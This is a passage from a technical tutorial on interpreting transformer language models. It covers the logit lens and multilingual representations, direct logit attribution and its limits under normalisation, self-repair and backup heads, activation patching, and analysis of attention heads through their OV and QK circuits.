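
$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{average over } t \text{ of } \cos^2(w_t, h)}{\text{average over } s, t \text{ of } \cos^2(w_s, w_t)}.$$

A typical unembedding row has an energy of about 100%. For translation into Chinese, Llama-2-70B went through three phases:

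| Layers | Uncertainty of the lens's prediction | Token energy | Leading language | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits, close to the maximum of 15 | about 20% | none | input space: assembling words and context |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English | concept space |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese | output space: choosing a word in the target language |

Wendler and colleagues prefer the reading that the middle layers hold a concept that isn't specific to any language but lies closer to the unembedding rows of English words. The low token energy supports this reading over one in which the model translates "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into Chinese, because a vector that mostly represented an English output word should have a much higher token energy.

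The softmax also exaggerates small differences between logits. Suppose a concept vector gives "flower" a logit of 12 and its Chinese equivalent a logit of 9, and no other word comes close. The lens then shows 95% English and 5% Chinese, although both logits are high. The tokenizer also contributes to English's head start, which was smaller where the target language had single-token words. When the task was to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of Chinese rose as early as that of English.

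Later work with the logit lens shows that the leading language depends on the model. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) compared three models translating from English into Chinese. English led in Llama 3.1-8B until the final layers, while Chinese led through most of Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, which had extra training on Chinese. In Aya-23-8B, whose training data was more balanced, several languages appeared in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, though English was still the strongest. The Japanese result is somewhat uncertain because Japanese and Chinese share characters. For that reason, *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a study of Japanese, classifies tokens only as English or non-English.

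Languages other than English can also appear in lens readouts when they are absent from the input. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) examined a model given English recordings and prompts. Among the top readouts that were real words, 52.6% were English and 38.5% Chinese. The paper concludes that the model represents a concept independently of language and that the lens returns the nearest token.

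*From Stories to Features* (2026) compared concept vectors in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9b. Similarities between concepts were fairly consistent across the models, but the lists of 20 words that each concept promotes had an average overlap of only 0.028, where 1 means identical lists. The words a concept decodes to therefore depend partly on each model's unembedding.

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same residual vectors, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. The logit lens gave the most English. The tuned lens favoured the task's languages, as expected, because it is trained to match the final output. Wendler and colleagues had avoided it for that reason. The third method does not use the vocabulary. It estimates which region of the residual stream each language's text occupies, then identifies the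 region a new vector falls in. It also favoured the task's languages, most clearly in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1. The methods agreed more closely in the most multilingual models, such as Apertus, because all three found little English in the late layers.

The region method also isn't neutral, because it learns from text in known languages and may pick up the script or tokens of the prompt, regardless of which language the model uses for the concept. Similarity between languages is also ambiguous. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that the hidden states of widely used languages are more similar to those of English, and interpreted this as convergence towards an English-centred pathway. But similarity is symmetric, so a space that all languages share equally could produce the same result.

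| What the vector is compared with | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| single unembedding rows (logit lens) | English leads in the middle of Llama-2 | the vector scores English words higher than their translations |
| unembedding rows as a group (token energy) | low until the last layers | most of the vector is not an output word in any language |
| the model's final prediction (tuned lens) | the task's language leads | the output language is already predictable |
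| regions occupied by each language's text | the task's language usually leads | the vector still carries traces of the language of the text |
| vectors for the same problem in English | widely used languages are more similar | these languages share much of their representation |

The unembedding also contains directions that correspond to differences between languages. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) averaged the differences between unembedding rows for pairs of translated words to get directions for 28 language pairs. The directions were largely separable, with more overlap between related languages. Adding them to activations shifted the odds between words but gave only limited control over the generated text. These results describe the space the model uses to produce its output, and don't show what language, if any, the middle layers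 use.

The strongest evidence that meaning and language are separate comes from copying head outputs between prompts. Feucht and colleagues copied the outputs of 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. Llama-2-7b then produced the word from the Spanish prompt, but in Chinese. When they instead copied the outputs of another set of heads, which carry information about the task, the word stayed the same and the language changed.

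Even this doesn't rule out a literal English pivot, because the concept heads could carry the English word "child" and the model could translate it into Chinese at the end. A better test would use distinctions that English lacks. French "savoir" and "connaître" both translate to "know" in English, but to "wissen" and "kennen" in German. A model that passed only the English word through its middle layers would lose this distinction when translating from French into German.

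## Attributing a prediction to parts of the model

The final residual vector is a sum of component outputs, so once the divisor of the final normalisation is fixed, each logit is also a sum with one term per component (plus a constant). Direct logit attribution computes these terms from a single run of the model. It treats each component's output separately, unlike the logit lens, which uses the whole hidden state. It can show, for example, which heads raise the logit of "cup" relative to "glass" after "She poured the milk into the".

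### Splitting a logit, step by step

1. Run the model and save what each component adds to the residual stream at the position that makes the prediction. Call these outputs $c_1, \dots, c_n$, counting the embedding and the biases among them. Their sum is the final vector $h$.
2. Compute the divisor $\sigma(h)$ from the whole vector and use it for every component. Dividing each output by its own length would give terms that don't add up to the logit.
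3. Choose two tokens to compare, $t$ and $s$, and subtract their reading directions, $u_t - u_s$. These already include the gain and, for LayerNorm, the subtraction of the mean.
4. Take the dot product of each output with this difference and divide by $\sigma(h)$.

The result is

$$z_t - z_s = \sum_i \frac{(u_t-u_s)^T c_i}{\sigma(h)} + (w_t-w_s)^T b.$$

The last term comes from the bias of the final LayerNorm and is not attributed to any component. It is zero in a model with RMSNorm. The total should match the model's logit difference up to rounding, so comparing the two is a good test of the code. Zhang and colleagues leave normalisation out of their formulas for simplicity, but computing contributions to the actual logits requires both the divisor and the gain.

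The same method can split an attention layer into heads or an MLP into neurons. If the model normalises each MLP's output, as in the case Hewitt describes, splitting the MLP into neurons requires freezing a second divisor.

In the three-token model without normalisation, suppose the text is "A B" and the head at position 2 gives weight 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. The value is 1 for A and 0 for B, so the head writes 0.6 times (0, 1).

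| Part | Vector | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path (B's embedding) | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Head | (0, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Total | (0, 1.6) | 1.6 | 0 | −1.6 |

The softmax gives A a probability of 0.80. Without the head, it would be 0.67.

### Why to split a logit difference

Logits are defined only up to a shared constant, so the head's contribution of 0.6 to the difference between the logits of A and B is meaningful, while its 0.6 for A alone has no absolute meaning.

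A common way to get a definite number from a single token's logit is to subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, as *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) does. This compares the token with the vocabulary average, so a component that raises "cup" and "glass" equally would get a large score for "cup" without affecting the choice between them. When there is an obvious competitor, the difference between the two tokens' logits is more informative.

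Probabilities can't be split this way at all, because what a component adds to a probability depends on what is already there. If we start the toy model from equal probabilities of 1/3 and add the head's output first, A's probability rises by 0.21. If we add the direct path first and then the head, the head raises it by only 0.14. Log-probabilities have the same problem:

$$\log p_t = z_t - \log \sum_s e^{z_s}.$$

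A token's log-probability is its logit minus a normalising term, the log of the summed exponentials of all the logits. Only the logit splits into a sum of contributions from each component, so a component's effect on the log-probability depends on the order in which we add the components. The head raises A's log-probability by 0.48 if we add it first and by 0.19 if we add it last. Subtracting one token's log-probability from another's cancels the normalising term and leaves the difference between their logits, which does split by component.

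Probabilities still help us judge how important a contribution is in practice, because the same contribution of 0.6 matters far more when two tokens are nearly tied.

### What the frozen divisor hides

If the toy model applies RMSNorm before the unembedding, the final vector (0, 1.6) is divided by 1.13, so A's logit is 1.41. Attribution with the frozen divisor assigns 0.88 of this to the direct path and 0.53 to the head. But if we delete the head, the vector becomes (0, 1), the divisor falls to 0.71, and A's logit is still 1.41. The other logits don't change either, because the head only made the vector longer and normalisation removes differences in length.

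The attribution correctly describes how the 1.41 is made up in this run, but it doesn't predict what happens without the head. Rushing and Nanda derive a formula that connects the two. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the deletion, $z$ is the original logit and $a$ is the deleted component's attribution, then setting its output to zero changes the logit by

$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z - \frac{S}{S'}\,a,$$

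leaving out the bias. In the toy model $S/S'$ is 1.6, and the two terms are 0.85 and −0.85.

Small changes in the divisor can matter too. Suppose a token's logit is 15, a head contributes 0.3 of it, and deleting the head shrinks the divisor by 2%. Rescaling then adds about 0.3 to the logit, which cancels almost the whole loss. If the head instead contributes 0.3 to a logit difference of 3, rescaling adds only about 0.06. The effect is therefore smaller, but not zero, for logit differences between close competitors.

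Rushing and Nanda deleted one last-layer head in Pythia-160M and measured the divisor on the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on 100% when they used zero. They suggest that components tend to write in similar directions, so removing one shortens their sum. For another last-layer head, setting its output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's attribution was positive.

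Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the attribution error across all heads of GPT-2 small. They subtracted each head's output from the final vector, recomputed the normalisation, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's attribution. On 1,000 sequences, the average error was 49% of the average true effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30 to 66%. This figure is for single logits and for outputs set to zero, so it may overstate the error for logit differences. They then replaced each LayerNorm in turn with a version that has a constant divisor, fine-tuning the model between replacements. In the resulting model the error was 0%, because the two calculations are identical when the divisor is constant. Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 models raised the loss by only 0.03 to 0.10 on filtered test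 data.

Some neurons affect the prediction mainly by changing the divisor. Suppose the toy model's residual stream has a third coordinate that the unembedding multiplies by 0. Without a particular neuron, the final vector is (0, 1.6, 0), and the neuron adds (0, 0, 1.2). The neuron's attribution is 0 for every token, but the neuron lengthens the vector from 1.6 to 2, which shrinks all the logits by a fifth and lowers A's probability from 0.83 to 0.76.

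Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, showed that real models contain such neurons, called entropy neurons. These neurons are in the last MLP and have large output weights, but their effect on the logits is small and nearly uniform. In GPT-2 small, the unembedding maps the last dozen or so of its 768 singular directions to nearly zero, and entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions. The researchers set six entropy neurons to their average activation, once with the divisor frozen and once with it free to change. Freezing the divisor made the effect on the model's loss much smaller, in some cases only a small fraction of the total. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, freezing the divisor made no significant difference.

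Entropy neurons change the model's confidence but rarely its top prediction. GPT-2 small becomes very confident when a passage repeats, and preventing one entropy neuron from rising above its usual level reduced the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, by up to 70%. Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. Baroni and colleagues confirmed that these neurons act through LayerNorm. In their version of GPT-2 medium without LayerNorm, deleting the three strongest entropy neurons had no effect on the loss, and the model was overconfident. A component with a low attribution can therefore still matter when studying a model's confidence.

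### When later components erase an output

Attribution also treats a component's output as if it stayed in the residual stream until the end, although a later component can cancel it. Suppose the toy model without normalisation has a second head that cancels 90% of whatever the first head writes. Attribution gives the first head +0.6 for A and the second −0.54. The total is right, but deleting the first head lowers A's logit by only 0.06, because the second head then has nothing to cancel.

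Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found this in GELU-4L, a small model with four layers and a residual width of 512. They tracked the output of one first-layer head, L0H2, with the projection ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2},$$

which measures how much of vector $b$ is present in vector $a$. Here $b$ is the head's output and $a$ is the residual vector at a later point. The ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, together removing a median of 90.7% of the output.

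To test whether those six heads were responding to L0H2, the researchers subtracted L0H2's output from the input used to compute the heads' values. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the removal depended on the heads reading that output.

They also looked for prompts on which attribution would mislead. L0H2's output happens to align with the unembedding rows of "bottom", "State", "Church" and a double underscore. For each token, they wrote a prompt that it would naturally continue, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". Judged by its attribution, L0H2 appeared to help the model choose "bottom" over "top". But giving the head unrelated text as input left its attribution almost the same, so the head wasn't using the prompt to choose the word. Doing the same to the other heads with the highest attributions on these prompts changed their attributions a lot.

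Janiak and colleagues recommend comparing prompts with different correct answers, since a constant push towards "bottom" averages out when "bottom" is only sometimes right. This comparison catches offsets like L0H2's, but it would miss an output that depends on the prompt and is later erased. They studied one head in one very small model, so it isn't clear from this work how common such strong erasure is.

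### When later components compensate for a deletion

Deleting a layer's output can change a prediction less than attribution suggests, even though deletion also removes information that later components use. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) found this for most layers and prompts in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. The paper used factual prompts and deleted an attention layer's output by replacing it with that layer's output on other prompts. In the main example, which deletes the output of layer 18, attention layer 20 then contributed more to the predicted token, and late MLPs that had been lowering that token's logit lowered it less.

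Rushing and Nanda call this self-repair and measure it as the change in the logit minus the change in the deleted component's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and deleting it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair for individual heads in several model families on ordinary text, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the deleted head's contribution. They estimate that the final normalisation may account for 30% of it.

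*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives more exact figures for a well-studied case in GPT-2 small. The prompt is "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", and the measure is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Three heads, called name movers, copy the correct name. Deleting all three lowers the difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the direct contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68.

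To check that this rise matters, the researchers deleted the name movers again while holding the backups at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' contribution had risen, so something else may have compensated in turn. When the researchers froze the normalisation, the backups kept about 80% of their growth on a related measure, so rescaling can't be the main explanation.

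Gong and colleagues find backup heads by comparing the effect of deleting each head in the intact model with the effect of deleting it after the name movers have been removed. Ranking heads by the increase in effect identified the known backups with an AUC of 0.94, against 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. They also prove that no measurement of a single component in the intact model can always distinguish a completely inactive backup from an irrelevant component. This limits attribution, which would give both a score of zero.

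Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on after a deletion. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, pairing each statement with one that differed only in the claim it made. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' activations in steps from their normal value to their value on the paired statement. They then measured the contribution $E_r$ of each later component $r$, which followed approximately

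$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal run, 0 halfway between the two values and −1 at the paired statement's value. If $\mathrm{own}_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.4, the component contributes 0.1 in the normal run and 0.5 halfway. In a deletion experiment this looks like a backup waking up, but the component follows the same rule throughout.

Of 81 later directions (neurons or similar units), 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three steps also predicted the two steps in between fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. This is good evidence for a gradual response in this task, but weaker evidence that all self-repair works this way, since the study covers one answer position and selected directions linked to words for truth and falsity. Many smooth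 curves also look straight over a short range.

In this study normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because Rushing and Nanda deleted heads, which tends to shorten the residual vector. This study instead replaced a neuron's activation with its value on the paired statement, which need not shorten the vector.

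### Choosing between attribution, deletion and patching

Activation patching copies a component's output from one run of the model into another. The researcher usually runs a clean prompt and a corrupted one that should have a different answer, then copies one output from the clean run into the corrupted run. With $\Delta$ for the logit difference, the fraction restored is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

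In the toy model without normalisation, let the clean text be "A B" and the corrupted text "B B". The logit difference between A and B is 1.6 on the clean text and 1.0 on the corrupted text, where the head writes nothing. Patching in the head's clean output restores all of the missing 0.6. Patching the embedding at position 2 restores none of it, because the token there is B in both texts, but attribution assigns that embedding 1.0 of the 1.6. Both results are correct, because attribution covers the whole logit difference and patching covers only the part that changed between the two texts.

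| Method | Quantity it measures | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | what a component wrote directly towards one token over another, at the current divisor | to break down one prediction or choose components to test |
| Deletion | the change in the output when a component's contribution is gone and later components have responded | to find out whether the model needs the component |
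| Patching | how much of the difference between two prompts passes through a component | to find out what information the component carries |

Attribution patching uses gradients to approximate patching quickly. Baroni and colleagues expected it to become more accurate without LayerNorm, but it didn't on 480 prompts, so its errors must come mainly from other nonlinear parts of the model.

The effect of deleting a component also depends on the value that replaces its output. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to 0 on the true statement changes it more than making the statement false would. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, this is $\lambda = -2$, which is outside the range where they found a linear relationship. Replacing an output with its average is usually a smaller change than replacing it with zero, and using the output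 from a carefully matched prompt gives the clearest comparison.

When attribution and deletion disagree, three calculations with the same replacement value show where the gap comes from:

1. Replace the component's output in the final sum and keep the original divisor. If the replacement is zero, the logit difference falls by exactly the attribution.
2. Do the same, but recompute the divisor. The difference from step 1 is the effect of the final normalisation.
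3. Replace the output where the component writes it, and let the rest of the model run. The difference from step 2 is the response of later components.

Running attribution again on the model from step 3 shows which later components changed. A component whose negative contribution shrank was probably erasing or opposing the deleted component's output, and one whose positive contribution grew may be a backup. One can then repeat the deletion while holding that component at its original output, as Gong and colleagues did.

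A component with low attribution but a large deletion effect may be an entropy neuron, in which case the gap appears at step 2. If the gap appears at step 3, the component probably supplies information that later heads or MLPs use. A component with high attribution and almost no deletion effect may still have produced much of the prediction in the normal run. The conclusion should therefore specify whether it is about the component's contribution in the normal run or the effect of deleting it.

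### Late suppression in character counting

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) used several of these methods to study why language models miscount letters. They gave models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families prompts such as "The number of 'p's in apple is", with correct answers spread evenly over 1, 2 and 3. Most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Yet linear classifiers could recover the count from the residual vector at the end of the word with over 80% accuracy in most layers. The classifiers were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

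The researchers then took about 100 wrong answers and applied the logit lens before and after each attention layer and MLP. Each time, they subtracted the probability of the correct answer from the probability of the answer the model gave. They counted a component as suppressing the correct answer if it widened this gap.

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| second-to-last MLP | 4 points | negligible |
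| last attention layer | 9 points | 0.2 points |
| last MLP | 8 points | 7.5 points |

The paper also reports about 30 points for the final layer of the Qwen model, a figure that doesn't follow from the 9 and 8 in the table. Larger and instruction-tuned versions showed a similar pattern.

These results show that the last layers widen the gap, but not that they work against the correct answer. Suppose the logits of two answers differ by 0.5 and later components multiply all logits by 4. The gap in probability grows from 0.24 to 0.76, although no component has acted on either answer specifically. A component that adds 2 to the logit of "1" and 1 to the logit of the correct count also widens the gap, even though it raises the correct answer's logit. Splitting the logit difference by component would rule out scaling as the explanation, and looking at each answer's centred logit would help rule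 out the second explanation.

The choice of examples also matters, because the analysis includes only wrong answers and Qwen2.5-3B answers "1" almost regardless of the word. A late MLP that always favours "1" would seem to suppress the correct answer on these examples, yet it would help whenever the correct count is 1. "Favours 1" may therefore describe the MLP more accurately than "suppresses the correct answer".

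Patching gives some support for suppression. In Qwen2.5-3B, copying one late attention head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run made the clean answer less likely relative to the others, with a restoration score of about −10 to −15%. The effect is modest and comes from a head, whereas the main claim is about MLPs. A stronger test would be to replace the last MLP's output with its average and check whether the model counts better, including on words where the answer is 1.

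## Attention scores, value vectors and head outputs

Direct logit attribution gives each attention head a single number for its effect on a prediction. To explain that number, we have to trace the head's computation through its own spaces, from the attention scores to the vector it writes.

The earlier examples with the three-token model set the attention weights by hand. To compute them, let the head have $W_Q = (1, 0)$ and $W_K = (0, 2)$, and keep $W_V = (1, 0)$ and $W_O = (0, 1)$. On the text "B A", the head at position 2 then produces these numbers:

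| Quantity | From position 1 (B) | From position 2 (A) | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 0 | which position gets more weight |
| Attention weight | 0.88 | 0.12 | each position's share of the mixture |
| Value | 0 | 1 | what the head read, in its own units |
| Vector written | (0, 0) | (0, 0.12) | what each position adds to the residual stream |
| Effect on the logits of A, B, C | (0, 0, 0) | (0.12, 0, −0.12) | direct effect on the prediction |

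The head gives 88% of its attention to B, but everything it writes comes from A. B still affects the output because it takes weight away from A. Without B in the text, A would get all the weight and the head would write (0, 1). So a head can give a position a high weight but move little information from it, and that position can still influence the output.

As with logits, only the differences between one query's scores matter. Here the difference of 2 gives position 1 about $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of position 2. A bias added to every key changes all these scores equally, so it doesn't affect the attention pattern, but a bias added to the queries can.

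### Attention weight against contribution

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured how far weights and contributions diverge in BERT-base, an older model whose positions attend in both directions. In column notation, they write a head's output as

$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = W_O(W_V x + b_V),$$

and take the length of $A_{ij} f(x_j)$ as the contribution of position $j$. They ran the model on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, with a separator token after each paragraph.

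Earlier work had found that BERT's heads attend heavily to the separator token, and that changing those weights hardly affected the predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues also found heavy weights on the separator, but its contributions were small because the vector $f(x)$ was short where the weight was high. The rank correlation between the attention weight and the length of $f(x)$ was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and periods, and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This supports the view that a head attends to the separator when there is no useful information for it to move.

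BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words more through the length of $f(x)$ than through the attention weights. Rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but word frequency was almost unrelated to the weights (0.06). How much the length varies depends on the head. On average, the standard deviation of the length was 22% of its mean, but in the most variable head the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

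A second experiment compared results with reference answers. The researchers trained a German-to-English translation model five times and used its attention to match each English word with a German one. In the best layer, picking the German word with the highest weight gave an average error rate of 29.8%, and picking the one with the longest contribution gave 25.0%. Two standard alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. The contribution lengths were therefore more informative than the weights. Choosing a head by its average contribution was less reliable, since it worked in four of the five runs but gave an error rate of 77.5% in the other.

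Length ignores direction, however. Contributions of (3, 0) and (−3, 0) from two positions are both long and cancel completely, and a long vector can also point where no later component reads. If the claim is about the prediction, it is better to split the head's attribution by source position. Leaving out biases, position $j$ contributes

$$\frac{(u_t-u_s)^T A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j}{\sigma(h)}$$

to the logit difference between tokens $t$ and $s$, where $x_j$ is the normalised vector that the head reads. These terms add up to the head's attribution.

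### Measuring before or after the output matrix

Elhage and colleagues use a similar correction in their attention diagrams, multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$. They credit Kobayashi and colleagues with the same approach, but the two measures differ because Kobayashi and colleagues apply $W_O$ before taking the length.

Multiplying $W_V$ by 10 and dividing $W_O$ by 10, as in the earlier example, raises A's value-weighted attention from 0.12 to 1.2, but the head still writes (0, 0.12). Since each head can be rescaled separately, a longer value vector in one head doesn't show that this head writes a larger output than another.

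Comparing the lengths of value vectors within a head can also fail if the value space has more than one dimension. Suppose two positions have the values (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying the first coordinate of every value by 10 and dividing the first column of $W_O$ by 10 changes their lengths from 1 and 1 to 10 and 1, but doesn't change what the head writes. Elhage and colleagues use these lengths mainly to avoid being misled by attention to default positions, which a head attends to when it finds no match and where the value vector is small. This use is reasonable because a value of exactly zero is zero in every coordinate system.

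Measuring after $W_O$ removes this problem, because none of these changes affect $W_{OV}$. It also takes little compute, since the squared length of $W_O v$ is $v^T (W_O^T W_O) v$, and in GPT-2 $W_O^T W_O$ is only 64 × 64.

The value bias makes both measures ambiguous in another way. Attention weights add up to 1, so adding a constant to every value adds a constant to the head's output, which an output bias can cancel. Suppose we add 1 to every value in the toy model and (0, −1) to the output. On the text "B A", B now seems to contribute (0, 0.88) and A (0, 0.24), although the model still computes the same function. The difference between $f(\text{A})$ and $f(\text{B})$, which gives the effect of moving attention from B to A, is (0, 1) in both versions.

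| Change that leaves the outputs alone | Weight × length of the value | Weight × length after $W_O$ |
|---|---|---|
| multiply $W_V$ by 10, divide $W_O$ by 10 | 10 times larger | same |
| rescale one value coordinate, compensate in $W_O$ | positions can change rank | same |
| add a constant to all values, subtract its effect from the output | positions can change rank | positions can change rank |

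The finding about BERT's separator holds despite this objection, because a head that puts almost all its weight on a token with a nearly constant $f(x)$ writes nearly the same vector every time, however we divide up the biases. For other uses, we can subtract the average of $f(x)$ over many texts before measuring lengths.

Vectors from different heads are in the same space after $W_O$, so we can also add them. Kobayashi and colleagues sum over the heads and then take the length to measure what a whole layer moves from one position to another. To compare the heads' weights, Yao and colleagues recommend looking at subspaces of the residual stream. The rows of $W_Q$, for example, span the same subspace after any change of query coordinates, but cosines between singular vectors in two heads' private spaces can change.

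### Heads that share keys and values

When a group of query heads shares one $W_K$ and one $W_V$, each head still has its own $W_Q$ and $W_O$. Because they share $W_V$, all heads in the group have the same value vector at a given position. Their value vectors are therefore comparable, but comparing their lengths is useless because they are always equal.

Suppose the toy model has two heads that share $W_V = (1, 0)$. The first has $W_O = (0, 1)$ as before, and the second has $W_O = (1, 0)$. Both compute the value 1 from A. If both attend only to A, they differ only after $W_O$ is applied, when the first head raises A's logit by 1 and the second raises B's by 1.

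Queries from two heads in a group can also be compared in a way that queries from different heads normally can't, because both heads take dot products with the same keys. The dot product of a key with the difference between the two queries is the difference between the heads' scores for that key's position.

When a group of heads shares value vectors, replacing the value vector at one position changes the input to every head in the group. Testing one head alone requires replacing that head's attention-weighted sum of value vectors or its output.

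### The OV and QK circuits as tables

Elhage and colleagues connect a head's matrices to the vocabulary at both ends. This turns the head into two tables with one row and one column per token:

$$\text{QK circuit} = W_E^T W_{QK} W_E, \qquad \text{OV circuit} = W_U W_{OV} W_E.$$

The QK circuit is a token-to-token table. Its rows stand for the token at the attending position and its columns for the token that the head might attend to. In the toy model it contains these scores:

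| Attending token | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The OV circuit is a token-to-logit table. Its columns stand for the token that the head attends to, and its rows for the token whose logit changes:

| Logit of | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 0 | −1 |

For the text "B A", the first row of the QK table gives scores of 2 for B and 0 for A. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Weighting the OV table's B and A columns by these values and adding them gives the effect on the logits, (0.12, 0, −0.12).

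Once the attention weights are fixed, a head's effect depends only on which tokens it attends to and how much, not on the attending token. This limits what one head can do. In a one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit links "keep" with "in" and "at", the OV circuit links "keep" with "mind" and "bay", and neither circuit can represent which preposition goes with which noun.

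Judging an entry requires both tables. A large number in the OV table has no effect if the head never attends to that token. Scores in different rows of the QK table aren't directly comparable, because adding a constant to a row doesn't change the softmax output. Elhage and colleagues say there is no clear right way to normalise the scores. Each table has about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000.

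In a one-layer model without MLPs or position vectors, the two tables describe a head completely, except for the normalisation. A head in a later layer also receives the outputs of earlier components, so its tables describe only its response to the embeddings.

### Testing whether a head copies

A head copies if attending to a token makes that token more likely to come next. The evidence is on the diagonal of the OV circuit, where each token meets its own logit, but a diagonal with 50,000 entries still needs a summary. Elhage and colleagues use eigenvalues. A list of numbers $v$ is an eigenvector of the table $M$ if

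$$M v = \lambda v,$$

and the factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to that combination of tokens raises the same combination of logits. The combination might consist of plural words with positive entries and singular words with negative ones, which would mean that each group promotes itself and suppresses the other.

The equation compares a list in token space with a list in logit space. These are different spaces, and we can equate them only because the entries of both follow the same vocabulary in the same order. If we renumbered the outputs alone, the table would contain the same information but have different eigenvalues. A translation model with separate vocabularies for its two languages would have no natural version of this test.

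The calculation doesn't require the full table, because the nonzero eigenvalues of $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ are also those of $W_V W_E W_U W_O$, which is only 64 × 64. A random matrix tends to have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, along with many complex ones. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model had mostly positive eigenvalues, and counted them as copying heads. They reached the same conclusion by reading the largest entries of the tables.

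They also list weaknesses. The eigenvalues add up to the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal, so positive eigenvalues mean that tokens raise their own logits on average. Individual tokens can still do the opposite. For example, the table

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has the eigenvalues 1 and 2, but the second token lowers its own logit by 1. This can happen because the eigenvectors needn't be perpendicular.

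The toy model fails differently. A raises its own logit by 1 and C lowers its own by 1, so the trace is zero. All three eigenvalues are also zero, as they would be for a head that does nothing.

The arbitrary constant in the logits also affects the test. Adding (1, 1) to every unembedding row, as in the earlier example, turns A's and C's columns in the OV table into (2, 1, 0). The trace rises from 0 to 2, so the head appears to copy. Subtracting the average unembedding row before running the test prevents this.

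One alternative is to count how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, or has its own logit among the few it raises most. This treats each token separately, but a strict count misses a head that copies "Ralph" with a leading space as "Ralph" without one. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. None of these tests defines this looser sense of copying well.

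$W_{OV}$ maps the residual stream to itself, so its eigenvalues show whether the head writes back the directions it reads, regardless of how those directions affect the logits. Elhage and colleagues found heads whose $W_{OV}$ has large negative eigenvalues and which attend mostly from each position to itself. These heads may delete information from the stream this way.

### Why tests on GPT-2 start after the first MLP

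The tables above feed token embeddings straight into a head, which often works badly on GPT-2 small. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023), a study of one head in that model, replaces $W_E$ with $\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$, the output of the first MLP when given that embedding, and calls this the effective embedding. The calculation skips the first layer's attention, so each column still depends on only one token.

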